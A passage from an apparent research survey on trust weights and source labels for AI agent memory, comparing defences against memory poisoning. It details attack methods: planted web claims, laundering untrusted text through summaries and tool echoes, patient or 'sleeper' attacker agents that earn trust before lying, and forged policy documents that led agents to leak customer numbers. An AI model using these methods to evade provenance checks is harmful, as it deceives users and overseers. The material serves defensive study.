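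| Accuracy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Suppose the metro operator's website is right 90% of the time and travel blogs are right 70% of the time. Two blogs that contradict the operator have a total weight of 1.69, which is less than the operator's 2.20, so the operator is more likely to be right (62%). Three blogs have a total weight of 2.54, so the blogs are more likely to be right (59%). Adding the accuracies instead would give the wrong answer for two blogs, because 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 0.9.

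Each source's weight depends only on its own accuracy, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out in an analysis of voting. A designer could therefore add a new source without revising the other weights.

As in Nous, though, the weight grows with the number of possible answers. With five equally likely answers, the operator's weight is 3.58 and each blog's is 2.23, so two blogs that agree outvote the operator. Their agreement counts for this much because two honest sources seldom make the same mistake when there are four wrong answers to choose from. But an attacker can plant the same wrong answer in as many sources as necessary.

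### Why the rule is hard to apply to memories

The first difficulty is that nobody knows the sources' true accuracies. If a source got 90 of 100 checked claims right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94, so its weight could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.8. The problem is worse with short records, since a source that has been right three times out of three has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight.

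For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a weight equal to the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight stays finite but undervalues a single excellent source. The operator would get 0.4 and each blog 0.2, so two blogs would tie with it. They also consider a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about each source's accuracy. If every accuracy is equally likely at first, a source with k correct claims out of m gets a weight of ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1)). A source with three correct claims out of three then gets 1.39, and one with no record gets zero.

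Copied claims are a more serious problem. Suppose all three blogs copied the same post. The rule gives them a total of 2.54, but there is only one piece of evidence, worth 0.85, so the operator's claim should win. Such copies can arise in an agent's memory without an attacker, since a web page, a summary of the page and another agent's message about it may all become separate entries. To apply the rule correctly, the system would have to trace every entry to its origin and count each origin once.

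An attack also makes a channel's accuracy vary from question to question. Based on the earlier figures for Karunanidhi's mixed corpus, untrusted text would get a weight of 2.75 across the whole store but −1.10 on an attacked question, so no single weight is right for both.

### Ranking is a different problem

A log-odds weight measures how far a report should shift a belief once the system considers it, whereas a ranking weight affects whether the model reads the report at all. A designer therefore couldn't work out how to rank memories from a log-odds weight, even a perfectly estimated one.

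Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give AI-generated text a weight of 0.30. They use it as a multiplier, so an AI-generated page needs about 3.2 times the similarity of a peer-reviewed paper to rank equally. If 0.30 were instead the page's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, its log-odds weight would be −0.85, and every claim on the page would count as evidence for the opposite.

Ranking weights don't add up across memories, either. Three independent blogs together are stronger evidence than the operator, but each blog is scored separately, so if k is 1, the model may see only the operator's notice. Most memories in a store also don't contradict each other. The user's remark that the Paris metro was crowded may be accurate, but it doesn't help answer a question about Lisbon.

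The best ranking weight therefore depends on k, on what else is in the store, on how the model handles conflicting text and on which mistakes do more harm. I know of no formula that covers all of this.

 
In practice, a designer has to try several values and measure the agent's answers.

### A test of hand-picked weights

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their weights on 120 health documents. Ten of these were planted with false or misleading medical claims and labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. They used ten queries, two on each of five topics, including vaccine safety and cancer screening. For each query, the system chose five documents from 15 candidates.

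| Source type | Initial weight | After ten queries of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Precision, the share of returned documents that were relevant to the query, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 2.4 to 3.6 documents in every five. But the share of planted documents hardly fell, from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 documents returned over all ten queries. Four queries returned one fewer planted document, two returned one more, and four returned the same number, which could easily be chance.

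This is a weak result, given that a planted document labelled as user-generated needed about 2.4 times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to rank equally. It probably happened because the 15 candidates often included fewer than five good matches from better sources, which left places for the planted documents.

The gain in precision is harder to explain, because the weights contain no information about a document's topic. Removing planted documents can explain only a small part of the gain. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon define relevance by topic, independently of source type, but their learning rule refers to the source types expected to be relevant to each query. This suggests that relevant documents in the corpus tended to come from highly weighted sources. If the answers had been in blogs, the same weights might have lowered precision.

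They also tried three sets of weights on four of the queries, with different gaps between the highest and lowest weight. Without weights, precision was 0.50. A gap of 0.25 raised it to 0.55, while gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. They conclude that their result isn't very sensitive to the exact gap they chose, 0.65. But the four queries have only 20 result places in total. The comparison also leaves out planted documents, so it doesn't show how wide the gap should be for security.

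The last column of the table comes from a simple learning rule. After each query, a source type's weight rose by 0.015 if the type was one of those expected to be relevant. It fell by 0.025 for a planted document and by 0.005 otherwise. This feedback came from the answer key, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that a deployed system wouldn't have one.

No weight fell during the run, so the test never showed the rule demoting a bad source. Demotion would also be slow, since it would take 22 recognised planted documents to bring peer-reviewed research down to the level of user-generated text. The four lowest weights didn't move, because no documents of those types reached the top five. This is a general problem with learning from retrieved documents. A source with a low weight seldom appears in the results, so there is little evidence for raising its weight.

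### Scoring agents by their conduct

*SuperLocalMemory* keeps a trust score for each agent that writes to the store. Certain kinds of behaviour raise or lower the score:

- A verified recall adds 0.015, a consistent write 0.01 and a low error rate 0.02.
- A contradictory write subtracts 0.02, a sudden burst of activity 0.025 and flagged content 0.03.

The system divides each change to an agent's score by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals the agent has had so far, so the score of an agent with a long history changes slowly. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete memories.

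The evaluation ran simulated agents for 200 operations each, using a Bayesian version of the score that started at 0.667. Honest agents ended at about 0.945, and an agent that was malicious throughout ended at 0.048. A "sleeper" agent switched to contradictory memories after 100 operations, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to block it.

Under the step-by-step formula above, where agents start with a trust score of 1.0, an agent with no history would need about 42 contradictory writes to fall below 0.3. After 100 good signals it would need about 84, and after 1,000 about 461 (assuming the score can't rise above 1). An attacker who behaves well for longer can therefore plant more memories before the system reacts. The trust score doesn't yet affect ranking, so blocking the agent wouldn't lower the ranking of memories it has already written.

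This system needs no answer key, but its feedback mostly measures consistency rather than truth. A false claim on a subject the store has no memories about contradicts nothing, so it could earn the attacker trust. An honest agent that reports a changed departure time contradicts the old one and could lose trust.

New agents start with a high score of either 1.0 or 0.667. If registering an agent is easy, an attacker whose score has collapsed can return under another name. Starting everyone near zero would prevent this, but honest new agents would then be unable to write.

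### When tasks succeed or fail

Xiong and colleagues give trust scores to individual memories and adjust them according to task results. Every memory the agents used gains 0.03 in trust if the task succeeds and loses 0.05 if it fails. Each memory also has a utility score, which moves a fifth of the way towards +1 after a success or −1 after a failure. To rank memories, the system adds 0.8 times the utility and 0.5 times the trust to the similarity, then subtracts penalties for risk. The system learns the trust and utility scores, but the designers chose the 0.8 and 0.5 that weight them.

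This rule gives credit to memories that did nothing to earn it. If a memory's tasks succeed with probability s, its trust rises on average when

0.03s > 0.05(1 − s)

which means s > 0.625. The false hotel budget would gain trust if the assistant kept retrieving it for easy tasks that it didn't affect, such as finding the hotel's address. True memories lose trust if the agents mostly use them on hard tasks. In one test without an attack, undefended agents running Gemma succeeded on only 34% of LongMemEval tasks. At that rate, most honest memories would probably lose trust.

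*When to Forget* (2026), which also learns a memory's worth from task outcomes, avoids this problem in simulation by retrieving eight of 100 memories at random for each task. As a result, no memory is tied to harder tasks than any other. Real agents retrieve memories that match the task, a case the simulation doesn't cover.

A new memory's starting trust depends on whether the task that produced it succeeded. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, a memory from a successful task started at 0.78 and one from a failed task at 0.42. A memory needs a trust of at least 0.62, and must pass several other checks, to be shared with the whole team. An attacker could therefore meet the trust requirement by writing a false memory during a task that succeeds for other reasons. A memory that started at 0.5 would need only about four more successes than failures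 to meet it. This number is approximate because a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it.

The feedback came from the benchmark's reference answers. To see how much this mattered, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the feedback in tests on AppWorld with eight agents, three of which the attacker controlled. A task counted as a success if at least half of the honest agents got it right. Damage was the share of honest agents' outputs that drew on a poisoned memory and failed.

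| Version | Task success | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Utility scores no longer learn from results | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| No feedback from reference answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

Learning from correct answers clearly helped. But in the second version, the agents did about as well as with no such feedback, even though trust scores still rose and fell with results. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the utility scores. No version removed only the trust updates, so their separate effect is unknown.

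A deployed agent has no reference answers. It would have to judge its own success or ask the user, and a convincing false answer might satisfy both the agent and the user.

### Testing agents on known answers

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that discuss a question over ten rounds while one of them, an attacker, keeps arguing for a wrong answer. Its weights apply to agents' messages rather than stored memories, but the problem of earning trust is the same.

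The system's owner sets the weights by asking questions with known answers and marking each agent's first reply, before the others can influence it. Abedini and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- **Warm-up:** Each agent answers ten questions, and its trust is its accuracy squared. An agent that gets 80% right has a trust of 0.64 from then on.
- **Random checks:** Every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates trust on a random 20% of the questions in the main run.
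- **Both:** The warm-up sets the starting values, and the random checks continue afterwards.

The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of honest agents' initially correct answers that became wrong. The rate counts only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. The patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then starts lying.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
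|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no trust weights | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary attacker, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Patient attacker, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Patient attacker, both | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up helped every model against the ordinary attacker, but against the patient one it was far worse than having no trust weights. An attacker that gets all ten warm-up questions right has a trust of 1.0, more than an honest agent that makes a few mistakes, and the prompts tell the other agents to follow whoever has the most trust. Continuing the checks after the warm-up undid much of the harm, but with three of the five models the attack still succeeded more often than it had against a group without trust weights.

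Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, because the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up. Random checks are harder to anticipate, but they would still miss an attacker that answers honestly on everything except the one decision it targets.

A new source must either take the warm-up or start at 0.5 and wait for the checks. This is practical for another agent or for a tool whose answers someone can verify, such as a flight-status service. It's much less practical for the web, where an agent can't test the author of every page.

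### A trust setting that did nothing

A later version of SuperLocalMemory used trust to decide how fast memories fade. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) gives the rule as

λ_eff = λ × (1 + 2(1 − τ))

where λ is the normal rate of forgetting and τ is the trust score of the agent that wrote the memory. A memory from a fully trusted agent fades at the normal rate, and one from an agent with zero trust fades three times as fast.

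*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that this rule never had any effect. The program ran it for every fact, but before looking up the trust score, it checked whether the table of facts had a column for the author. The table had none, so the program used the default of τ = 1, which turns the formula into λ_eff = λ. Nothing crashed and no error appeared in the logs.

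The missing information was in a neighbouring table that another part of the program was already reading. That table covered about 70% of the facts, but only 106 of its 4,340 entries gave the author's name in a form a person could read. The fix had not yet been made when the paper was written.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar fault in the part of the system meant to learn how much to trust each source. After 629 observations, all 37 sources still had a score of exactly 0.5. Every observation had recorded a reward of 0.5, the default when there was no feedback.

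These neutral rewards also made the scores harder to change later. The score is α / (α + β), and a reward r adds r to α and 1 − r to β. Starting from α = β = 1, a single success raises the score by 0.167. After 200 neutral rewards, the same success raises it by only 0.0025. The system in effect treated missing feedback as evidence that every source was average. A better rule is to leave α and β unchanged when there is no feedback.

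Both faults were hard to notice because the code ran and the count of observations kept rising, as they would in a healthy system. Bhardwaj and colleagues have since added two automatic checks. One tests whether any learned score has moved from its starting value, and the other tests whether the data a feature needs is in the database. But the first check passes if a single score has moved, even when all the others are stuck.

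A more direct test is to store two identical facts, one from an agent with a trust of 1 and one from an agent with a trust of 0, and see whether the second fades faster. A developer could then check whether the agent retrieves different memories as a result, and whether its answers improve. Aegis's default trust weight would pass the first test because it changed the scores, but it made no measurable difference to the answers.

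## What happens to the channel label when a memory is summarised, echoed or repeated?

A trust weight helps only if a memory still has the right label when the agent retrieves it. But agents constantly rewrite what they store, and each rewritten memory is a new entry with a new writer. Lin and colleagues compare this to the way people can remember a claim but misremember where they heard it. Similarly, a stranger's claim can return as the agent's own experience or as a message from another agent. Researchers call this loss of a low-trust origin "laundering".

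### One web claim, four entries

Suppose the travel assistant's browsing tool fetches the page with the planted sentence "the hotel budget for Lisbon is €400 a night". The system labels it as web text and gives it a trust weight of 0.4. Three ordinary events follow:

1. The session ends and the assistant summarises it. Its note reads "Lisbon trip: hotel budget €400 a night".
2. The assistant looks for hotels with a trusted booking tool and passes it €400 as the price limit. The tool returns "12 hotels within your €400 budget".
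3. The expenses agent, a calendar agent and a hotel agent read the note, and each stores its own message about a €400 budget.

A naive system labels each entry by whoever wrote it last. Under taint propagation, a derived memory instead inherits the lowest trust among its sources:

label(m) = min{label(s) : s is a source of m}

In the table, the naive system is assumed to give the user, the assistant's notes and the booking tool the same trust weight, 0.7.

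| Entry | Naive label | Label with taint propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Web, 0.4 | Web, 0.4 |
| Assistant's summary | Assistant, 0.7 | From the web, 0.4 |
| Booking tool's result | Trusted tool, 0.7 | From the web, 0.4 |
| Three agents' messages | Three agents that seem to agree | From the web, 0.4 each |

Whether the summary gets the naive label or the inherited one decides which memory ranks first. When the user asks about her hotel budget, the product rule scores the planted page at 0.328, just below her own remark at 0.350. If the assistant's summary matches her question as closely as the page did, the naive label raises its score to 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.574, and the false budget ranks first. With the inherited label, the summary stays at 0.328. MAP-Graph's penalty for untrusted ancestors serves the same purpose.

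As with the copied blog posts, the system has to trace the three agents' messages to their common source so that it counts them as one piece of evidence.

Aegis's rule that a program can't assign a trust level above its own doesn't prevent laundering if the assistant's own notes count as internal. The assistant can then label its summary of a web page as internal without breaking the rule.

The formula for taint propagation also leaves out the hardest step, finding the sources. Software can check what it passed to a tool, but a model writing a summary may have read thirty memories and used only two. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, because no general method can decide whether a text influenced the model. Only a check outside the model can remove that label. OpenClaw's rule for web results does much the same,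 but only until the end of the turn.

Some software discards the channel label even earlier. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that coding agents can mistake outside text for the user's words if they flatten a conversation into plain text before summarising it, while agents that keep the speaker in a separate field avoid this.

### MemLineage's family tree of memories

Ouyang and Hou try to work out which sources influenced a new memory. In MemLineage, every entry has its writer's digital signature and a list of parents, the memories in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the entry. The simplest setting gives every parent a weight of 1, and another uses a second language model to score each parent. Ouyang and Hou also propose measuring the model's attention to each parent, which requires access to the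 model's internals, but they haven't tested this.

MemLineage numbers its trust levels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. The level of a new memory c is

level(c) = max{level(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

where p is a parent, w(p, c) is its weight and τ is a threshold. This is taint propagation limited to parents with enough influence. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewritings as long as every link in the chain is above the threshold. The agent can still use an untrusted memory to answer questions, but an action gate blocks payments and other sensitive actions that depend on it.

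A chain of summaries can easily break that condition. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each later step. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label lasts through four rewritings but is lost at the fifth, where the link's weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. MemLineage treats a memory with no strong parent as fully trusted, so the €400 budget would get the same label as something the user had typed.

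A designer can reverse this default and block any sensitive action that relies on a memory with no known parent. But in Ouyang and Hou's analysis, that also blocked a legitimate reminder the user had stored directly, because the reminder had no parents either.

Their main test used scripted attacks and a scripted agent, so each attack either always worked or never did. There were three kinds:

- an entry from a writer the system didn't recognise
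- a poisoned record that the agent had signed as its own
- a harmless-looking outside text that became a harmful memory when the agent summarised it

Signatures alone stopped only the entry from the unknown writer, because a signature proves who wrote an entry and the agent had written the other two. MemLineage stopped all three, but it used the setting that gives every parent a weight of 1. That setting can't underestimate a link, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would estimate the links.

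Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with live models. The agent summarised a document from an outside supplier in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, it made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex and 2 of 10 with GPT-5.4 mini. With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but the samples are so small that their true failure rates could still be as high as 16% and 28%, respectively. A third model, GPT-5.2, never made the call even without a defence.

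### Labelling claims instead of whole memories

One label per memory works badly when a summary mixes sources. Suppose a note reads "prefers aisle seats; hotel budget €400". The user supplied the seat preference and a web page supplied the budget. With a single label, the agent will trust either the budget too much or the preference too little.

Xu and colleagues label each claim separately. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall follows what they call a non-amplification rule:

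authority(claim) ≤ min{authority(s) : s supports the claim}

Summarising information can't give it more authority than its weakest source had. The one exception is when the platform itself records an approval, such as the user confirming a particular purchase; the words "user confirmed" in a memory don't raise its authority.

The firewall applies the rule just before the agent acts. For each important value in the tool call, such as an account number or a web address, it looks for the retrieved memories that supplied it. If it can't tell which memory did, it uses the lowest trust level among all the retrieved memories. The trust required depends on the action: looking something up requires only external text, continuing a saved workflow requires the user's history, and sending, buying, deleting or changing a password requires the user's confirmation. The planted budget could therefore influence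 a hotel search but couldn't justify a booking.

Matching a value to a memory is a narrower task than tracing everything that influenced the model, and closer to what an action gate needs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates what causes an action from what supports it, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

Xu and colleagues found that laundering is common when nothing prevents it. They had several small models write memories from outside text without tracking its source. In tasks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tools, between 96% and 100% of the attacks produced a memory that presented outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of the attacks produced such a memory, but only 8% led to a harmful action. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the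 store is free of mislabelled memories.

In another test, with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defence. The firewall stopped all of them and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. A filter that searched finished summaries for signs of an outside source stopped no attacks, because the summaries no longer contained those signs. The system therefore has to record the source before it summarises.

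The firewall's perfect score is partly due to how Xu and colleagues built their cases. Every legitimate high-risk action had a recorded confirmation and none of the attacks did, so a gate that checks for confirmations was almost certain to succeed. When they introduced errors into the records, forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of the attacks through, and marking 10% of the actions as less risky than they were let 11.2% through.

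### A store with no labels to lose

Many shared stores never record a source. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepare business reports from a shared document store. By default, the store doesn't show where a document came from, so an outsider's upload has the same standing as the company's own policies. After each session, the agents save their reports to the same store, where later sessions can retrieve them.

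Ahad and colleagues added documents that imitated compliance policies and led agents to include customer or patient numbers in their reports, which the real rules prohibited. The agents were trying to follow the rules but had no way to tell who had issued them. Of 70 such documents, 65 passed two specialised safety filters and changed the reports of agents running gpt-oss-20b. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

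The missing source also makes the failure hard to diagnose. Ahad and colleagues took 64 cases in which a planted document had done harm and applied three automated methods for finding the cause. One method identified the language model as the cause every time, another did so half the time, and the results of the third didn't show whether the model or the memory was at fault. A company that relied on the first method would retrain its model and leave the document in the store.

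Labels don't help if they are lost between sessions. FIDES tracks trust labels while an agent works but doesn't save them with the stored text. In 101 of 110 tests, it lost the document's label when a new session began, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues then stored an "external" label with each uploaded document and, before an agent read the document, removed any instructions about which fields to report. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. But they acknowledge that a summary of the document would get an internal label, and the attack could start again from the summary.

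### Defences that an attacker can alter

Louck argues that laundering works because defences judge a memory by something the attacker can change. The attacker can use the agent's own summaries, echoes from trusted tools, or several planted copies that seem to confirm each other. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to memory x, and let t be any sequence of these three changes. The defence is malleable if there is some x and some t for which

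D(t(x)) > D(x)

Laundering raises a memory's authority without approval from the user or a trusted source. A defence is non-malleable if it always prevents this. A score based on wording is malleable because a summary changes the wording, and a derivation record is malleable if a summary can break its links.

Louck states three theorems about a small model of an agent's memory, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirmations. A program called TLC checked every state the model could reach:

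1. **Wording and derivation links aren't enough.** Any gate that relies on them can fail. The attacker gets an untrusted memory into the store, a paraphrase hides its origin, and the agent acts on it.
2. **The system must fix the origin at writing.** Without this step, an untrusted memory can again cause an action.
3. **A fixed origin is enough when combined with confirmations.** None of the 3,270 reachable states contained an unsafe action.

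To extend the third theorem to larger memories, Louck used TLC to check that no single step can break the safety condition. Louck then argued, partly by hand, that this holds for any number of memories and sessions.

The theorems follow quite directly from how the model represents a paraphrase. In the model, paraphrasing edits a memory in place and can change its wording and links but never its origin, so it can't affect a gate that checks the origin. A real agent usually saves its summary as a new entry, so some part of the system has to identify the sources and copy their label across. The model leaves out this step, which is where MemLineage can go wrong.

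### Two confirmations or the user's approval

Louck's remedy fixes each memory's origin when it enters the store and passes the lowest trust on to anything derived from it, including a trusted tool's output. Before a payment or another consequential action, it checks the value that matters most, such as the payee:

1. If no untrusted memory led to the value, it allows the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, it allows the action.
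3. If the user has just approved this exact action, it allows the action and cancels the approval so that nobody can reuse it.
4. Otherwise, it blocks the action until the user confirms it.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. For a bank account number, the two sources might be a company's supplier register and the bank itself, but web pages would not count, no matter how many there were.

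Louck tested the remedy against four alternatives on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives attack success rates for direct and laundered attacks. The last column shows how often each defence allowed a legitimate action automatically when its key value came from an untrusted source and nobody had confirmed it.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Unconfirmed legitimate action |
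|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content trust score | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage (derivation links) | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's remedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five methods allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. The content trust score stopped every direct attack but had no effect on laundered ones. Lineage failed against summaries and tool echoes but resisted planted copies, because the copies kept their links to an untrusted source.

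The 68% and 47% are results for simplified rules that Louck wrote to represent each type of defence, not for published systems. The lineage rule trusts a memory once a summary has removed its link to the web. MemLineage can fail this way when a judge sets its weights, but it's harder to fool when it counts everything in the context as a parent. The content rule is meant to represent *SuperLocalMemory*, among others, although that system scores the agent that wrote a memory, not the wording. *SuperLocalMemory* would probably still be vulnerable to summaries, since a trusted agent's note about a web page would get the agent's score.

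In a test with three models, a stricter lineage rule, which blocks an action when a memory's history is unclear, cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero. But 74% of attacks through tool echoes still succeeded, because the memory's most recent source really was a trusted tool. The rule also blocked every legitimate action whose memories had an unclear history.

Louck's remedy also worked with a real memory system, Mem0. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, which could easily have destroyed the labels, so Louck kept them in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't edit. The attack success rate fell from 50% to zero over 96 runs, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without a defence.

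These results depend on the original labels being right. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's false output gets a trusted label. Requiring two sources limits the damage when the attacker uses that tool to confirm an untrusted memory. In Louck's tests, no attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. But if the compromised tool supplies the payee, no untrusted memory is involved, and the remedy allows the payment at the first step without requiring confirmation.

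The remedy also controls only actions, so it would stop the assistant from booking a €400 room because of the planted budget, but not from telling the user that her limit is €400. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence, including this one. A trust weight that uses the inherited label could still help with such answers by ranking the false budget below the user's own remark.

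Louck tested repeated claims with several copies planted in one agent's memory. The tests excluded memory shared between agents, so they don't cover the expenses, calendar and hotel agents that repeated the €400 budget to each other.

### When distrust spreads

A derived memory can inherit a low-trust label but can't lose it without some kind of approval, so the share of low-trust memories tends to grow. Security researchers call this label creep. Suppose 5% of an assistant's memories come from the web and each summary combines ten memories chosen at random. The chance that a summary contains no web text is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the summaries get a low-trust label. If the assistant then combines ten of these summaries into a longer one, the chance that it contains no web text is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real summaries usually cover one conversation rather than a random mixture,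 so the label should spread more slowly.

Once almost all memories have the same low label, trust weights no longer distinguish them, and similarity alone decides the ranking again. Partial label creep can be even worse. Suppose the assistant deletes the user's original message about her €150 limit and keeps only a summary that also draws on a web page. The summary gets a weight of 0.4, so her remark's score falls from 0.350 to 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.200. The planted budget, at 0.328, now ranks above it, so the attacker benefits from the low trust that the true memory inherited.

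Cautious labelling often attributes influence to text that had none. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes 140 scenarios in which no untrusted text affected the outcome, and FIDES flagged 94 of them. Ouyang and Hou found a similar problem in 13 legitimate tasks where the agent's context contained both trusted and untrusted text. The agent completed none of them under a rule that blocked every sensitive action in such a context. When they instead checked each value in the tool call separately, and replaced the attacker's values with trusted ones where possible, the agent completed nine and used none of the attacker's values.

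Finer labels therefore recover some of the loss. *AgentKernel* labels individual memories because giving a whole session its worst label would make most of the memory unusable. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent running Qwen3-8B, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, but it missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. None of the 34 attacks in that test succeeded.

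Estimating influence can also fail when sources overlap. NeuroTaint, the system introduced in *Ghost in the Agent*, wrongly flagged only one of the 140 scenarios with no influence. But it wrongly flagged all 14 of a separate set of harmless scenarios, where several sources covered overlapping topics. Such overlaps are common in an agent's memory. If a web page and the user both mention a Lisbon hotel budget, the system may not be able to identify which one a summary came from.

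How far labels spread also depends on how the agents and tools are arranged. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated agent systems that varied in size, in the connections between agents and in the tools each agent had. Some features of the layout closely predicted the loss of usefulness, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96. A designer could therefore slow the spread, for example by giving web access to only a few agents. But no layout could prevent it, and the study concludes that systems also need a way to remove labels.

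*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, a method that lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for one stated purpose. Louck's confirmations are an example. When Louck removed the confirmations and kept the fixed origins, attacks still failed, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

Endorsement also gives attackers a new target. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that the program that raises a memory's trust must sit outside the language model and resist manipulation. It also argues that each approval should cover a specific value. If the user confirms that her limit is €150, the assistant can trust that figure again without trusting the rest of the summary. The assistant could avoid asking her by keeping her original message, with its original label, next to any summary.

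## Does the language model heed a source label once it reads the memory?

A trust weight affects whether a memory reaches the model and where it appears in the context. If the system passes on only the text, the weight has no further effect. Suppose k is 2 and the planted hotel budget ranks second. The model receives "the hotel budget for Lisbon is €400 a night" right after the user's remark about €150, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

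A model doesn't always act on what the system retrieves, though. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised e-mails and calendar invitations to five kinds of memory agent, each running on four models. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents later retrieved the planted memory in about 94% of tests. Across all four models, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of tests. ExpeL, which stores past action plans as examples rather than facts, was the most resistant, but the attack still changed its behaviour in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model.

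How a memory is presented therefore seems to matter, and a designer could try writing the source label into the text, for example "[web page, untrusted]". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether this works.

### One false memory and nothing to check it against

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tests an agent that decides whether Alice may use various resources. Clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin, and owner. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's only information is a memory that she is an admin. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine her clearance.

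Kwon worded the false claim in the prompt several ways and tried each wording on five models. The table shows the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
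| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a source mostly made no difference, while hedged wording sharply reduced the wrong grants. Kwon concludes that agents obey confidence and ignore the source. The results support the claim about confidence better than the claim about the source. The flat statement already led the models to grant everything an admin could do, so an official-sounding source could not raise the rate. And "a user states" is a weak warning, since many designers rank the user among the most trusted sources. The table doesn't include a stronger one, such as "untrusted web page".

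The source also made no difference in a second task, in which the agent approved expenses against an inflated budget. All five models wrongly approved 38% of requests whether the budget figure had no source or came from a user or a forged authority. Hedges worked less well than in the first task, and "probably" had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

Some hedges have little effect. When the memory described Alice as "reportedly" an admin, four of the five models granted as many requests as when it stated this as fact. Kwon read the models' stated reasons and found that GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt when they granted a request, even if they repeated it. Sonnet pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of the 19 requests it granted. Stronger models generally gave hedged memories less weight, and GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay.

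### A tag, an instruction and a second source

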